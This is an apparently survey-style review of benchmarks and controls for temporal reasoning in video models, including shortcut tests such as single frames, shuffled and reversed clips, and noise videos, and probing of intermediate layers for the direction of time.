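Always choosing the latest picture is therefore right only when there is a single future candidate, which happens in 25% of the questions, so it is no better than guessing. A model that could only tell future pictures from past ones, and then guessed among the future ones, would average (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4, or about 52%, so 52% is a better baseline than 25%.

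Li and colleagues also ran the control that was missing in 2018, giving five models only the candidates. The models averaged 26.3% over all four subtasks, compared with 40.7% with the full input. Recognising likely endings from the candidates alone barely helped them. Choosing the picture most similar to the last observed frame scored about 26.5% on the next-picture subtasks.

Two further controls are harder to interpret. On the next-picture subtasks, the models averaged 40.6% with the full sequence, 35.6% with only its last frame and 31.7% with the frames shuffled. With only the last frame, the models kept about two thirds of their advantage over chance, so most of that advantage did not require comparing frames. Shuffling lowered scores more than removing all the earlier frames did, probably because a shuffled sequence usually ends at the wrong moment and misleads the models about how far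 the action has progressed. The drop after shuffling therefore does not cleanly measure how much the models use motion.

None of the five models reached 52% on average across these subtasks. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 44.9%. Because of the cost, Li and colleagues ran GPT-6 only on the hardest subtask, in which the observed frames are first-person and the candidates show the scene from an outside viewpoint. It scored 62.2% indoors and 58.1% outdoors, compared with previous bests of 32.9% and 34.3%. People scored about 97%. The researchers did not run GPT-6 on the candidates-only control, so it might have used cues in the pictures that weaker models missed.

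### Predicting an event or a moment

A filmed video shows only one of the futures its opening frames allow, but in a simulation the laws of motion are fixed and the future is known exactly. *DynaPix* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10,000 scenes of colliding objects and had models choose the true later frame from four. Some questions concern the scene just after the next collision, others the scene one or two seconds later, and the rest a short, loosely defined future.

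| Accuracy (chance 25%) | After a collision | After a set time | Short future |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, majority vote | 58.3% | 83.3% | 73.9% |
| VLM2Vec (similarity only) | 71.1% | 24.1% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 64.7% | 27.3% | 42.0% |
| The same, trained on answers | 73.9% | 36.6% | 61.1% |
| The same, trained on explanations from the simulator | 92.4% | 45.4% | 96.7% |

Nguyen and colleagues found that, before any training on the task, the open models they tested could often find the scene after a collision but not the scene after a given time. They interpret this as a gap in "temporal anchoring", meaning that models can link a prediction to an event but not to a length of time.

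The best untrained score on the collision questions is a reason for caution. VLM2Vec beat the human majority by almost 13 points, although it has no step that works out what will happen. It turns the question and each candidate into lists of numbers and picks the closest match. This works partly because in 70 of the 249 collision questions, all three wrong pictures come from a different scene, so matching the objects is enough. A system that solved those 70 and guessed on the rest would score 46%, close to the 44.6% of CLIP, an older model that matches pictures to text. VLM2Vec must have used more than object matching, perhaps the way objects look just after they collide.

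The questions about elapsed time are the better test of prediction, since no similarity method scored much above chance on them and people found them easy. The human sample was small, with 59 questions across the three types. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their question types differ in more than the anchor. They list experiments that would resolve this, including candidates-only and shuffled-video controls, but have not run them.

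Training made a large difference, as in the comparison of training protocols on UCF101. Qwen3-VL-8B's score on the short-future questions rose from 42.0% to 96.7% after training on explanations that another model wrote from the simulator's records. But the trained model still scored 64.0% on questions about one second ahead and only 37.6% on questions about two seconds ahead.

### The wrong answers decide what a task tests

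In *Not Another Text Benchmark*, Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed models the first eight frames of a video of a simulated stack of blocks and asked them to choose the last eight from four options. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69.6%, people 80% and the other models between 17 and 42%. The wrong options were the true ending played backwards, the opening played backwards, and a sequence with its middle frames out of order. This version of the task is closer to an arrow-of-time task than to prediction, because only the correct option runs in natural order and a model that can recognise normal playback can choose it without the opening frames.

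A second task of theirs shows how much the form of the answer options matters. Models watched a whole video and identified what happened just before or after a named action. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73.9% when the options were written descriptions and 30.0% when they were sequences of frames. People scored only 44% on the visual version. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the model's gap to weak visual reasoning, and replacing the written distractors with harder ones lowered its score only to 71.5%. But the visual options include the correct frames in reverse, which has no real equivalent in the written options. The visual score alone would have suggested that the model barely knew the order of events, even though it could often choose the correct written description.

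### Putting frames in order

Another way to avoid generating pictures is to give the model all the future frames and ask it to put them in order. Zhou and Berg (2015), in *Temporal Perception and Prediction in Ego-Centric Video*, had already tested people and computer models on two simple prediction tasks in first-person video. People and models both did well. Adapting a model to a particular person or environment improved it significantly, so part of its skill came from familiarity with the person or setting.

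*ENACT* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used simulated household robots. A model receives the first picture and the list of actions that follow, then arranges the shuffled later pictures to match. The score is based on how many neighbouring steps are consistent. GPT-5 fell from 84.6% for sequences of three pictures to 46.9% for sequences of ten, while people stayed around 95%. Some of the decline occurs because longer sequences are harder to guess. With the first picture given, a sequence of three has two possible orders and a sequence of ten has 362,880. But the long sequences are solvable, since people did about as well on them as on the short ones. *Burn After Reading* (Song, Du and colleagues, 2025) likewise found a substantial gap between people and 38 models on a set of tests that included ordering images.

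Ordering tasks also have a shortcut. When a video is cut into pieces, the last frame of one piece is almost identical to the first frame of the next, so matching these frames is enough to restore the order. *Visual Jigsaw Post-Training Improves MLLMs* (2025) trains models to reorder six clips, and trims 5% of the frames from both ends of each clip to prevent this. Edge matching uses continuity only in the sense that neighbouring frames look alike.

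The strongest current models are nearly perfect on short sequences. *EvOrderBench* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two actions came first from four or six frames of real video. When the frames were enough to determine the order, GPT-6.1 Sol was right 97.7% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 96.8%.

Feng and colleagues also built inputs that don't show the order of events. In one, a lamp is off and a notebook is closed at the start. Both have changed by the end, but nothing in between shows which changed first. The correct response, as specified in the instructions, is that the order is unclear. GPT-6.1 Sol gave this response on 96.9% of such inputs. MiniCPM-V4.7, an open model, gave it on only 21.6%, although it scored 93.9% when the frames did show the order. If the test had offered only the two possible orders as answers, these models would have looked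 almost equally good.

The unsupported answers were also right more often than chance. When open models chose an order that the frames did not establish, and kept it after the answer letters were swapped, they were right in 58 to 84% of cases across the thirteen model set-ups with usable estimates. Given only the written descriptions of the actions, they did no better than chance. The frames must therefore contain hints about the order without establishing it, and a forced-choice test scores a good guess from such hints as understanding of time. Future frame selection in 2018 was also a forced choice. At the earliest cut-off, a network had to pick a frame after seeing 0.4 seconds of video, which was often too little to determine how the clip would end.

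## Can a network solve a temporal task without using time?

A network can solve a temporal task without using time if the videos contain a shortcut. Future frame selection in 2018 may have rewarded networks for recognising endings. In dynamic texture videos, a network that saw only single frames identified the movement 76.4% of the time. Researchers look for shortcuts by altering the input and checking whether the score changes. They show the network one frame, reorder the frames, remove the appearance from every frame, or pair each video with a nearly identical one that needs a different answer. The results are easy to misread because most of these alterations change more than the researcher intended.

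### Clues from cameras and editing

In the arrow-of-time task, no single frame can reveal a clip's direction, because the clip contains the same frames whether it plays forwards or backwards. But Wei, Lim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Using the Arrow of Time*, found that footage can contain other shortcuts. They trained a convolutional network on optical flow from UCF101, and it judged the direction correctly for 98% of the test clips.

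The network's accuracy came partly from the black borders on about 46% of the videos. Compression leaves faint traces of brightness in the black that change unevenly over time, so the flow algorithm detects different movement there when a video is played forwards than when it is played backwards. When Wei and colleagues made the borders completely black and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 90%. They then grouped the clips that the network classified most confidently. In some groups the camera tilted down and in others it zoomed in, which suggests that the network had learned the habits of camera operators. On the videos that software could stabilise, removing the camera's movement lowered accuracy from 88% to 75%.

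Ghodrati and colleagues also measured their main arrow-of-time scores on UCF101. Unless they removed the borders and the camera movement, their networks could have used both to solve the task.

Compression traces mattered less. Codecs such as H.264 often predict each frame from earlier ones, which might leave a trace of the original direction. Wei and colleagues collected 16,900 shots without this kind of compression, then encoded one copy forwards and another backwards. Accuracy stayed between 58.1% and 59.1% for every combination of training and test version. But their network received only optical flow, so one that receives pixels might still detect a trace.

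On 147,000 cleaned clips from Flickr and 58,000 from Kinetics, the networks reached 81% and 79% accuracy, compared with 81% and 83% for people. These scores could still depend on an unidentified cue. Better evidence comes from 67 shots that Hollywood directors deliberately reversed. The network trained on Flickr classified 76% of them correctly, compared with 80% for people, and a cue peculiar to Flickr videos would not have helped it on these film shots.

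### Showing the network one frame

A single-frame test keeps the static content of one frame and removes every difference between frames. If the score barely drops, the task did not require time. A large drop is harder to interpret. *What Makes a Video a Video* (Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2018) showed this with C3D.

C3D takes 16 frames as input, so the simplest way to test it on a single frame is to repeat that frame 16 times. This lowered its accuracy from 79% to 54% on UCF101 clips and from 47% to 31% on Kinetics. The 25-point drop on UCF101 may not be due entirely to the loss of motion. C3D was trained on moving clips, so a frozen one was unfamiliar, and the chosen frame might have missed the moment that identifies the action. Huang and colleagues corrected for both problems without changing C3D.

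1. A second network, the generator, turns one frame into 16 frames with invented movement. It learns by matching the features that C3D computes for real clips, and it never receives action labels.
2. A selector tries several frames from the clip. It passes each one through the generator and C3D, and keeps the frame that gives the most confident answer. Because it handles each frame separately, it learns nothing about the real movement.

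With both corrections, the drop shrank to 6 points on UCF101 and 5 on Kinetics. About three quarters of the apparent effect of motion on UCF101 had come from how the test removed motion.

Huang and colleagues call the 6 points an upper bound on the effect of motion, but the true figure could be higher. The selector gives C3D many attempts at the same clip, which the original test did not. The generator also adds motion of its own, so C3D may still respond to motion. The experiment shows that C3D rarely needs the clip's original motion.

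The average also hides large differences between actions. For around 40% of the classes in UCF101 and 35% in Kinetics, C3D did about as well without the real movement. It could recognise walking with a dog from the dog, while recognising push-ups and juggling depended most on motion. *Only Time Can Tell* (2019) identified the classes that require temporal information and found that video models ranked differently on them than on the full datasets.

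A low single-frame score can also mean that the image model was weak. In *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding*, Buch, Eyzaguirre and colleagues (2022) therefore built a strong single-frame system called the atemporal probe. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, turns a handful of frames into features. A small transformer receives these features without their order and picks one frame. The system then chooses the answer whose text best matches that frame. Only the transformer is trained for the task.

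| Accuracy | One frame, no selection | Atemporal probe | Best earlier video model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSR-VTT-MC | 84.8% | 93.2% | 92.1% |
| How2QA | 50.1% | 65.1% | 60.9% |
| NExT-QA | 43.7% | 49.2% | 50.4% |

A model using one well-chosen frame outperformed the video models on two of these question-answering benchmarks and nearly matched them on NExT-QA, which was designed to test causes and temporal order. Choosing the frame raised the score on How2QA by 15 points. Even counting questions could often be answered from one frame that showed enough of the items.

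Buch and colleagues then used several such probes to find the NExT-QA questions that a single frame is not enough to answer. On this subset, the atemporal probe scored 20.2%, where chance is 20%, and an existing video model scored 44.1%. The probe's low score means little, since they selected the questions for being hard for it. The video model's score is more informative because it shows that many of these questions are answerable, and that there is a large gap between the two systems that was not visible on the full benchmark. A stronger image model than CLIP might still answer some of these questions from one frame.

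A good single-frame score means that the video models did not need time, but they may have used it anyway.

### Shuffling and reversing the frames

Shuffling a video's frames keeps all the static information but destroys the order. Reversing them disrupts the video less, because neighbouring frames stay together and only the direction changes.

In *Rethinking Spatiotemporal Feature Learning*, Xie, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained two networks on frames in normal order, then tested them on frames in normal and reversed order. One network, I3D, has three-dimensional filters. The other, I2D, is the same network with two-dimensional filters, which make it almost insensitive to frame order.

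| Test videos | I3D, normal order | I2D, normal order | I3D, reversed | I2D, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics | 71.1% | 67.0% | 71.1% | 67.2% |
| Something-Something | 45.8% | 34.4% | 15.2% | 35.2% |

I3D's score on Kinetics did not change, but the network may still have used movement there. Many actions, such as juggling, look much the same played forwards or backwards. I3D's four-point lead over I2D might come from using this kind of movement, or from having more weights.

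On reversed Something-Something videos, I3D fell far below I2D. Reversing "pushing something from left to right" produces a convincing example of "pushing something from right to left", and I3D presumably chose the label that matched the reversed movement. If reversal had only deprived I3D of motion cues, static cues should have kept its accuracy near I2D's 35%. Its lower score is therefore stronger evidence of sensitivity to order than a fall to the level of I2D, which ignores order, would have been.

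A shuffled clip doesn't resemble any real video. The sudden jumps between frames may disrupt a network's recognition of objects and scenes as well as its use of motion, so a drop in accuracy on shuffled clips doesn't prove that the network had used motion. Researchers have avoided this unfamiliarity for Diving48 and Something-Something by training networks on shuffled frames as well as testing them on shuffled frames, but this produces a different network from the original.

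The absence of a drop can also mislead, because a capable model may infer the order from the content of the frames. For example, it can infer that a picture of a whole egg comes before a picture of an omelette.

Video language models raise a further problem, since they may answer from the text of the question. Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Lost in Time* on MVBench, a popular benchmark of 20 tasks that supposedly require temporal reasoning, and then built a stricter benchmark, TVBench. Its ten tasks use fixed question templates, and the wrong answers usually differ from the right one only in timing, number or direction. For example, both options for "What did the person do first?" are actions that occur in the video. The table gives the results for Tarsier-34B, the best model in their original comparison.

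| Input to Tarsier-34B | MVBench (chance 27.3%) | TVBench (chance 33.3%) | Opposite actions in TVBench (chance 50%) | Direction of movement in TVBench (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 35.7% | 34.4% | 54.7% | 29.7% |
| One random frame | 45.1% | 35.0% | 49.4% | 22.0% |
| Shuffled video | 61.2% | 38.0% | 55.6% | 18.1% |
| Reversed video | 67.7% | 27.2% | 19.1% | 4.3% |
| Normal video | 67.6% | 55.5% | 84.4% | 48.3% |

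Reversing the video made no difference on MVBench, but it pushed the score below chance on TVBench. The reason is visible in the two right-hand columns. The opposite actions are pairs such as putting on a jacket and taking it off. Tarsier-34B chose the wrong action for about 81% of the reversed videos, as a model that follows the order of events should. If the strange input had only confused the model, the figure would have been near 50%, as it was for shuffled videos.

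In a November 2026 update, Cores and colleagues report TVBench scores of 87.35% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 86.71% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The best open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, reached 79.09%. People scored 94.8% on a sample of 400 videos. The update includes no shuffled, reversed or single-frame results for the new models, so the evidence that the benchmark requires temporal information still comes from 2024 models. A single frame already helped slightly on one task, "What did the person do first?", where GPT-4o scored 62.1% from a random frame and 48.7% from the text alone. A 2026 model might get more out of a single frame, but this seems unlikely to account for most of the rise in scores.

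### Removing appearance from every frame

All the controls so far leave static information in place. Ilic, Pock and Wildes (2022), in *Is Appearance Free Action Recognition Possible?*, removed it and kept the movement. They started with an image of random coloured pixels, estimated the optical flow between successive frames of a UCF101 video, and moved the pixels accordingly. Each frame of the result looks like noise, but a figure doing push-ups becomes visible when the video plays.

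An image network trained on single frames served as a check that the noise frames were uninformative. It recognised 65.6% of actions from ordinary frames and 1.1% from the noise frames, which is chance level. It recognised 29.4% from images of the optical flow, in which moving outlines remain visible.

They then trained and tested 11 existing video architectures on the ordinary videos and on the noise videos. The table lists several of these architectures, along with the single-frame network and their own new design, E2S-X3D.

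| Network | Ordinary UCF101 | Noise videos | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, single frame | 65.6% | 1.1% | 64.5 |
| MViT (transformer) | 82.9% | 39.8% | 43.1 |
| SlowFast, slow branch only | 73.3% | 37.6% | 35.7 |
| SlowFast, fast branch only | 50.5% | 45.9% | 4.6 |
| SlowFast, both branches | 82.9% | 55.4% | 27.5 |
| X3D M (convolutional) | 81.5% | 58.2% | 23.3 |
| E2S-X3D (with optical flow) | 85.7% | 73.9% | 11.8 |

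The size of the drop is a poor guide to how well a network handles movement. SlowFast's fast branch lost only 4.6 points, but X3D M recognised far more of the noise videos. The fast branch's accuracy had less room to fall because it was already low on ordinary videos.

Ten volunteers took a version of the test with five classes of body movement. They recognised 98.9% of the ordinary videos and 89.8% of the noise videos, while the best existing network scored 71.5% on the noise videos. Ilic and colleagues conclude that networks do not develop anything like optical flow unless a designer builds it in. Low accuracy on noise is only indirect evidence for this conclusion, because a network may measure movement well on ordinary textures and poorly on random pixels.

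The success of E2S-X3D is also less surprising because the test favours the kind of flow it uses. It estimates optical flow with RAFT, the same program that Ilic and colleagues used to move the noise, so it largely recovers the information from which they made the videos. The flow input clearly matters, since replacing it with a second stream of ordinary frames lowered the score on the noise videos by 30.7 points. However, the noise videos omit whatever RAFT failed to capture in the originals, which probably includes flicker.

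The control is also limited because the networks learned from the noise videos before the test. Their scores therefore reflect only what each design can learn from movement when nothing else is available. A network trained on ordinary videos may learn to rely on the scene instead, even if it could have learned the movement. *Appearance-free Action Recognition* (2026) addresses this problem by testing whether people and models can go from ordinary videos to noise videos without practice.

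### Pairs of videos with opposite answers

A benchmark can also block shortcuts through its choice of questions, which leaves the videos looking natural. Krojer and colleagues did this in Minimal Video Pairs, a 2025 benchmark of 55,000 multiple-choice questions about physical events. Each question comes with two nearly identical videos that require opposite answers. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* reports that a model earns credit only if it is right about both, and adapts the pairs to probe frozen encoders.

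The two videos in a pair share the same question and almost everything in the scene, so a model that relies on these gives the same answer twice and scores zero on the pair. Random guessing between two answers gets both right a quarter of the time. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) reports that the best model scored 40.2% and people 92.9%. If a model's successes on the two videos were independent, 40.2% on pairs would correspond to about 63% on single videos, so paired scores are lower than ordinary accuracies for the same ability. There seem to be no published scores for the video language models of 2026, and their progress on TVBench suggests 40.2% is out of date.

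*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, states that minimal pairs block solutions based on appearance alone. This holds only if no single frame shows the difference that decides the answer. If a cup ends up on the left in one video and on the right in the other, the last frame is enough. A paired benchmark therefore still needs a single-frame test. Failure on a pair is also ambiguous, because a model may handle time well but fail to make out a small object.

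### How well do current benchmarks hold up?

*Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the largest audit so far, suggests that many video benchmarks don't require much video. It tested 115 benchmarks, using up to 300 questions from each. On 35, a model that never saw a frame scored within five points of a model with the full video. For another 27, a single frame or written captions of the frames were enough, and 38 passed every test.

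On the 51 benchmarks with complete results for the tests of order, shuffling preserved a median of 96% of the original accuracy. This figure understates the importance of order, because accuracy includes lucky guesses. If a model falls from 60% to 57.6% on four-option questions, it keeps 96% of its accuracy but 93% of its advantage over chance. The correction is small, however. A continuous tenth of the video was enough to preserve a median of 78% of the original accuracy.

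Of 15 benchmarks presented as tests of temporal reasoning, six kept more than 90% of their accuracy when the frames were shuffled. But only seven of the 15 had resisted easier shortcuts that ignore frame order, such as using the text alone or a single frame. Order usually mattered for those seven, since six lost at least a quarter of their accuracy after shuffling.

Song and colleagues propose a way to report a score alongside such controls. Let *s* be a model's accuracy, *c* the accuracy of guessing, and *a* the accuracy of the best shortcut they could find. They subtract from *s* both *c* and the shortcut's advantage over chance, ε = *a* − *c*. The result, *s* − *c* − ε, simplifies to *s* − *a*. For Tarsier-34B on TVBench, the best shortcut in the table above is the shuffled video, so the adjusted score is 55.5 − 38.0 = 17.5 points. On MVBench, subtracting the accuracy on reversed video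 leaves nothing.

They note that a positive remainder rules out only the shortcuts tested. It also has to be measured again with newer models, which may get more from the same shuffled frames. Some benchmarks now include these controls. In *Grounding Video Reasoning in Physical Signals*, Osmanli, Cheng and Gong (2026) ask questions about 1,560 clips under four input conditions, including shuffled and masked frames, and recommend reporting the effects alongside overall accuracy.

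### What the controls cannot distinguish

Even a successful control doesn't show how the network uses the information. Tarsier-34B's reversed answers show that frame order affects whether it answers "putting on a jacket" or "taking off a jacket". It could detect how the arms and fabric move from frame to frame, or it could recognise a jacket on a chair in an early frame and on a person in a later one, then compare the two descriptions. Most video language models encode each frame separately, so comparing descriptions is at least as plausible for them as detecting movement.

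Both methods would fail on a single frame and give the opposite answer when the video runs backwards. Both could also solve a minimal pair. The noise videos would partly distinguish them, because descriptions of individual noise frames are useless. But a model might also fail on those videos because it can't cope with noise. These controls can show that a cue was unavailable, or that the network could do without it. Researchers have to examine the activations to find out which features produced the answer instead.

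## Why does a task score not reveal what the intermediate layers represent?

Even if a task has no shortcuts, so that only a network that uses frame order can do well, the score measures only the network's answers. Many different hidden layers can produce the same answers, so the first criticism by Kowal and colleagues, that proxy tasks do not interpret the intermediate layers, is logically correct.

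Splitting a network at any layer gives two parts. The first turns a clip x into activations h(x), and the second, a readout r, turns those activations into an answer, r(h(x)). The score depends on r and h together, so a network with a different h gets the same score if its r compensates for the difference.

Such a pair is easy to construct by applying any reversible operation T that mixes the layer's units at the end of the first part and undoing it at the start of the second. The answers are unchanged, because r(T⁻¹(T(h(x)))) = r(h(x)). If T is linear and the readout begins by multiplying the activations by a matrix W, training could have produced the matrix WT⁻¹ instead. A unit that responded only to movement may now respond to a blend of movement and colour, but the score on any task measured at the output stays the same.

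### Two networks and a light

Mixing the units keeps all the information in the layer. Two networks can also get the same score when their layers hold different information.

Suppose a light is on (1) or off (0) in each of two frames, x₁ and x₂, and all four combinations are equally common. The task is to say whether the light changed.

Network A has two units in its first layer. One computes max(0, x₂ − x₁), which detects switching on, and the other computes max(0, x₁ − x₂), which detects switching off. The output is their sum, so 1 means "changed" and 0 means "steady".

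Network B's first layer copies the two frames. Its second layer computes the same two differences as A's first layer, and the network outputs their sum.

| Frame one, frame two | Correct answer | First layer of A | First layer of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | steady | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| off, on | changed | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| on, off | changed | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| on, on | steady | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

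Both networks score 100%. We can then train a linear probe on the first layer of each network. The probe outputs "yes" if a weighted sum of that layer's units passes a threshold.

| Best possible linear probe of the first layer | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Did the light change? | 100% | 75% |
| Was the light on in frame one? | 75% | 100% |

In A, the sum of the two units gives the answer to the first question. In B, the four combinations form the corners of a square, with the "changed" cases at opposite corners. No straight line separates the "changed" cases from the "steady" ones, so a linear probe gets at most three out of four right.

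The other 75% has a different cause. A's first layer gives (0, 0) both when the light is off throughout and when it is on throughout, so it discards the information needed to tell these cases apart. On the second question, any probe, linear or not, must therefore give the same output for both cases and be wrong in one. B still has the information about change, which a probe with its own hidden layer could read perfectly.

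### Two real models with the same score

Two current video language models, Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL, also reach the same answers in different ways (Rahman, 2026, *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*). Both can get the frame order from the sequence of pictures or from position codes, which are numbers attached to each frame's features that mark its place in the clip. In an ordinary video, these two sources always agree.

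Rahman made the frame order and the position codes disagree by reversing only the frames, and then only the position codes. The questions were about gradual changes, such as whether a background turns from pink to blue. The table gives the share of answers that fit the original video.

| Input | Molmo2-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal video | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Frames reversed, position codes forward | 96.5% | 54.9% |
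| Frames forward, position codes reversed | 36.8% | 89.6% |

Molmo2 mostly followed the position codes. An inability to handle reversed video doesn't explain this, because in a separate test where the frames and position codes were both reversed, it usually described the reversed events correctly.

Some of these questions can be answered from a single frame, which reversal doesn't alter, so Qwen3-VL's 54.9% doesn't show that the model is undecided. On questions about the direction of movement, where chance is 25%, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the answer for the reversed frames 65% of the time and the answer for the original video 5% of the time. Molmo2-8B gave the answer for the reversed frames 8% of the time and the answer for the original video 67% of the time.

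The conflicting inputs show that two models with the same score, 97.2%, can rely on different sources for the order of events. The usual control, which compares the full video with a single frame, would have missed this because both models gained about 20 points from the full video. The conflicting inputs are artificial, and Rahman notes that results on them don't measure how often the models would fail on real videos.

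### What a score does establish

A good score does support one conclusion about the earlier layers, provided that each stage receives nothing except the output of the stage before it. In such a chain, processing can lose information about the video but can't add any. This is the data processing inequality. For any property Z of the video X, with layers h₁, h₂ and so on,

I(Z; X) ≥ I(Z; h₁) ≥ I(Z; h₂) ≥ … ≥ I(Z; answer),

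where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the answer reveals something about Z, every layer before it must contain at least as much information about Z.

When a task has two equally common answers, the answers of a network with accuracy p carry at least 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information about the correct one. If a network judges the direction of time correctly in 90% of clips, every layer therefore contains at least about 0.53 bits of information about the direction, out of the one bit needed to be right every time.

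The pixels also satisfy this inequality, so we can't use it to determine which layer turned them into something like a motion detector, how that layer stores the result, or how easily a later layer can read it. The half bit could also come from a shortcut, such as a compression trace that happens to correlate with the correct answer.

Many networks also don't meet the condition that information moves only from one stage to the next. Qwen3-VL passes features from intermediate layers of its vision encoder directly into the first layers of its language model, so information missing from the encoder's last layer could still reach the answer. The model also reapplies position codes in every attention block, which gives position information another route.

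Rahman's probes show the effect of this second route. A linear probe for frame order in Qwen3-VL-4B scored 0.27 at the input to layer 3 of the language model and 0.84 by layer 20. When the position codes were reversed, the score did not rise in this way. The readable signal for order therefore forms in the middle layers and depends on information the model supplies along the way.

### When a model fails the arrow-of-time task

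We can infer even less from a low score, because a later stage may lose information that an earlier one had. If Network A always answered "steady", it would score 50%, even though its first layer would still detect every change. The best evidence that real models lose information this way comes from the arrow-of-time task.

*Which Way Does Time Flow?* (Matta, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) builds a test for video language models from an earlier experiment on human perception. In that experiment, ten people watched 360 three-second clips in both directions. They misjudged the direction of 9% of the forward clips and 39% of the reversed ones. The test excludes clips of repetitive motion, which often looks natural either way, and keeps those on which people largely agreed. The remaining 212 clips show events such as falls, explosions and people cutting things up, and each is shown in both directions.

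People scored 89.2% on these clips, which is high partly because of how the clips were chosen. Among models, GPT-5 scored only 56.1%, GPT-4.1 scored 60.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro at a low reasoning setting did best with 61.1%. A shortage of frames does not explain the gap, since GPT-4.1 scored only 60.6% when given all 30 frames per second.

The models also tended to answer "forward". GPT-4o did so for 87% of the clips and scored 52.6%. This bias can hide information, because a model may encode some evidence that a clip is reversed, but too little to change its usual answer.

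There seem to be no published results on this benchmark for the frontier models of 2026. Given how well GPT-6.1 Sol did on EvOrderBench, 61.1% probably no longer reflects what the best systems can do. The difficulty remains on some tasks, though. In September 2026, Chakraborty and colleagues reported that more than half of the models they tested did worse than chance at finding the frames just before or after a named action.

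### Looking for direction inside the model

Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, tried to find out whether such models lose the direction of time in the vision encoder, the language model or the projector that connects them. They started with the encoder, freezing several encoders and training a probe on the final features of each with about 169,000 Something-Something clips, half of them reversed. They then tested the probes on the clips chosen by Matta and colleagues.

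| Frozen encoder | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| V-JEPA-H | 88.8% |
| V-JEPA-L | 85.0% |
| InternVideo2, stage 1 | 81.1% |
| InternVideo2, stage 2 | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL's encoder | 50.7% |
| Qwen2-VL's encoder | 49.5% |
| DINOv2 | 50.0% |
| People, for comparison | 89.2% |

The V-JEPA encoders are predecessors of V-JEPA 2. InternVideo2 is one encoder at two points in its training. In stage 1 it learns to fill in hidden parts of a video by reproducing the features of other networks, and in stage 2 it learns to match videos and images with text.

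A different measurement fits with V-JEPA's strong result. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compared the features of Something-Something clips with those of the same clips reversed. The average similarity was 0.41 for V-JEPA 2, 0.62 for VideoMAEv2 and 0.85 for VideoPrism, where 1 means the features point in the same direction. But the comparison is position by position, and reversal puts a different frame at almost every position, so even an encoder insensitive to the direction of time would show some change.

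Han and colleagues conclude from the table that encoders that handle frames individually fail to capture the direction of time. For DINOv2, the score of 50.0% follows from the probe. As they describe it, the probe takes a weighted average over all the features, so their order makes no difference. DINOv2 encodes each frame separately, so a clip and its reverse produce the same features in a different order. The probe must therefore give both the same answer and get exactly one right. A probe that also received the frame numbers might have done better.

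InternVideo2VL, the language model built on InternVideo2, scored 50.0% on the test both before and after further training on arrow-of-time questions with its encoder frozen. Han and colleagues contrast this with the probe's 81.1% on stage 1 and infer that the information does not reach the language model. However, InternVideo2VL is built on stage 2, where the probe scored only 49.5%. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of changing the encoder from the effect of everything after it.

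### The projector makes a difference

In a second experiment, Han and colleagues separated the two effects by keeping the encoder constant and comparing three projector designs. The first, a Q-Former like the one in InternVideo2VL, has a fixed set of learned queries that each gather information from the whole clip. The other two average neighbouring features and pass the results through a small network (an MLP). One averages over time, and the other only within each frame, which keeps all 16 time steps. The researchers trained each projector from scratch together with the language model, and varied the number of features it passed on.

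| Projector | Features passed on | From stage 1 | From stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Former | 256 or 1,024 | near 50% | near 50% |
| MLP, time averaged | 256 | 78.8% | 63.9% |
| MLP, time kept | 256 | 92.0% | 68.2% |
| MLP, time averaged | 1,024 | 91.8% | 70.3% |
| MLP, time kept | 1,024 | 95.1% | 73.1% |

With stage 1 as the encoder, the same frozen features scored either near 50% or 95.1%, depending on what came after them. Testing only the model with the Q-Former would not have shown that its encoder's features contained information about the direction of time.

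Han and colleagues say that the Q-Former disrupts temporal information. That may be true of the Q-Formers they trained, but it is less clear that the design is the cause. Their own probe also uses a learned query to gather information from the clip, and it predicted the direction from stage 1 with 81.1% accuracy. The Q-Formers were trained for only one pass through the data and may have needed more.

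Probes can also miss information that a layer contains. In the stage 2 column, the probe found no sign of the direction of time in the final layer, yet a language model with a suitable projector reached 73.1% with the same encoder. If the language model received the same final-layer features, as the set-up implies, then by the data processing inequality those features contain the direction of time, and extracting it took a larger readout than the probe.

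### Where stage 2 loses track of direction

Han and colleagues also trained a separate probe on each layer of the two encoders. In both, the direction was unreadable at the first layer and became readable from about the fifth. In stage 1, probe accuracy came close to human accuracy by layer 15, and the direction remained readable in the later layers. In stage 2, the direction was also readable in the middle layers, but probe accuracy fell sharply after layer 25 and was near chance at the end. A version of stage 2 with six billion parameters instead of one billion showed the same late decline.

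Matching videos to text is a plausible cause, since it is the difference between the two stages. Captions seldom depend on whether a clip is playing forwards, so the training does little to keep the direction easy to read from the last layers. Some of the information remains there, as the 73.1% shows.

A layer can also hold the direction in a form that one readout can use and another cannot. When Han and colleagues connected the language model to different layers of stage 1, its performance stayed near chance with the early layers and improved sharply only at layer 25, whereas the small probe had succeeded at much earlier layers.

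Finally, they built a repaired model from the stage 1 encoder, the projector that keeps all the time steps, and the language model Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on about a million general examples plus arrow-of-time questions. It scored 98.1%, nine points above the human score. Some of the added videos came from the same collection as the test clips, which may have raised the score, but the projector experiment reached 95.1% using only Something-Something videos.

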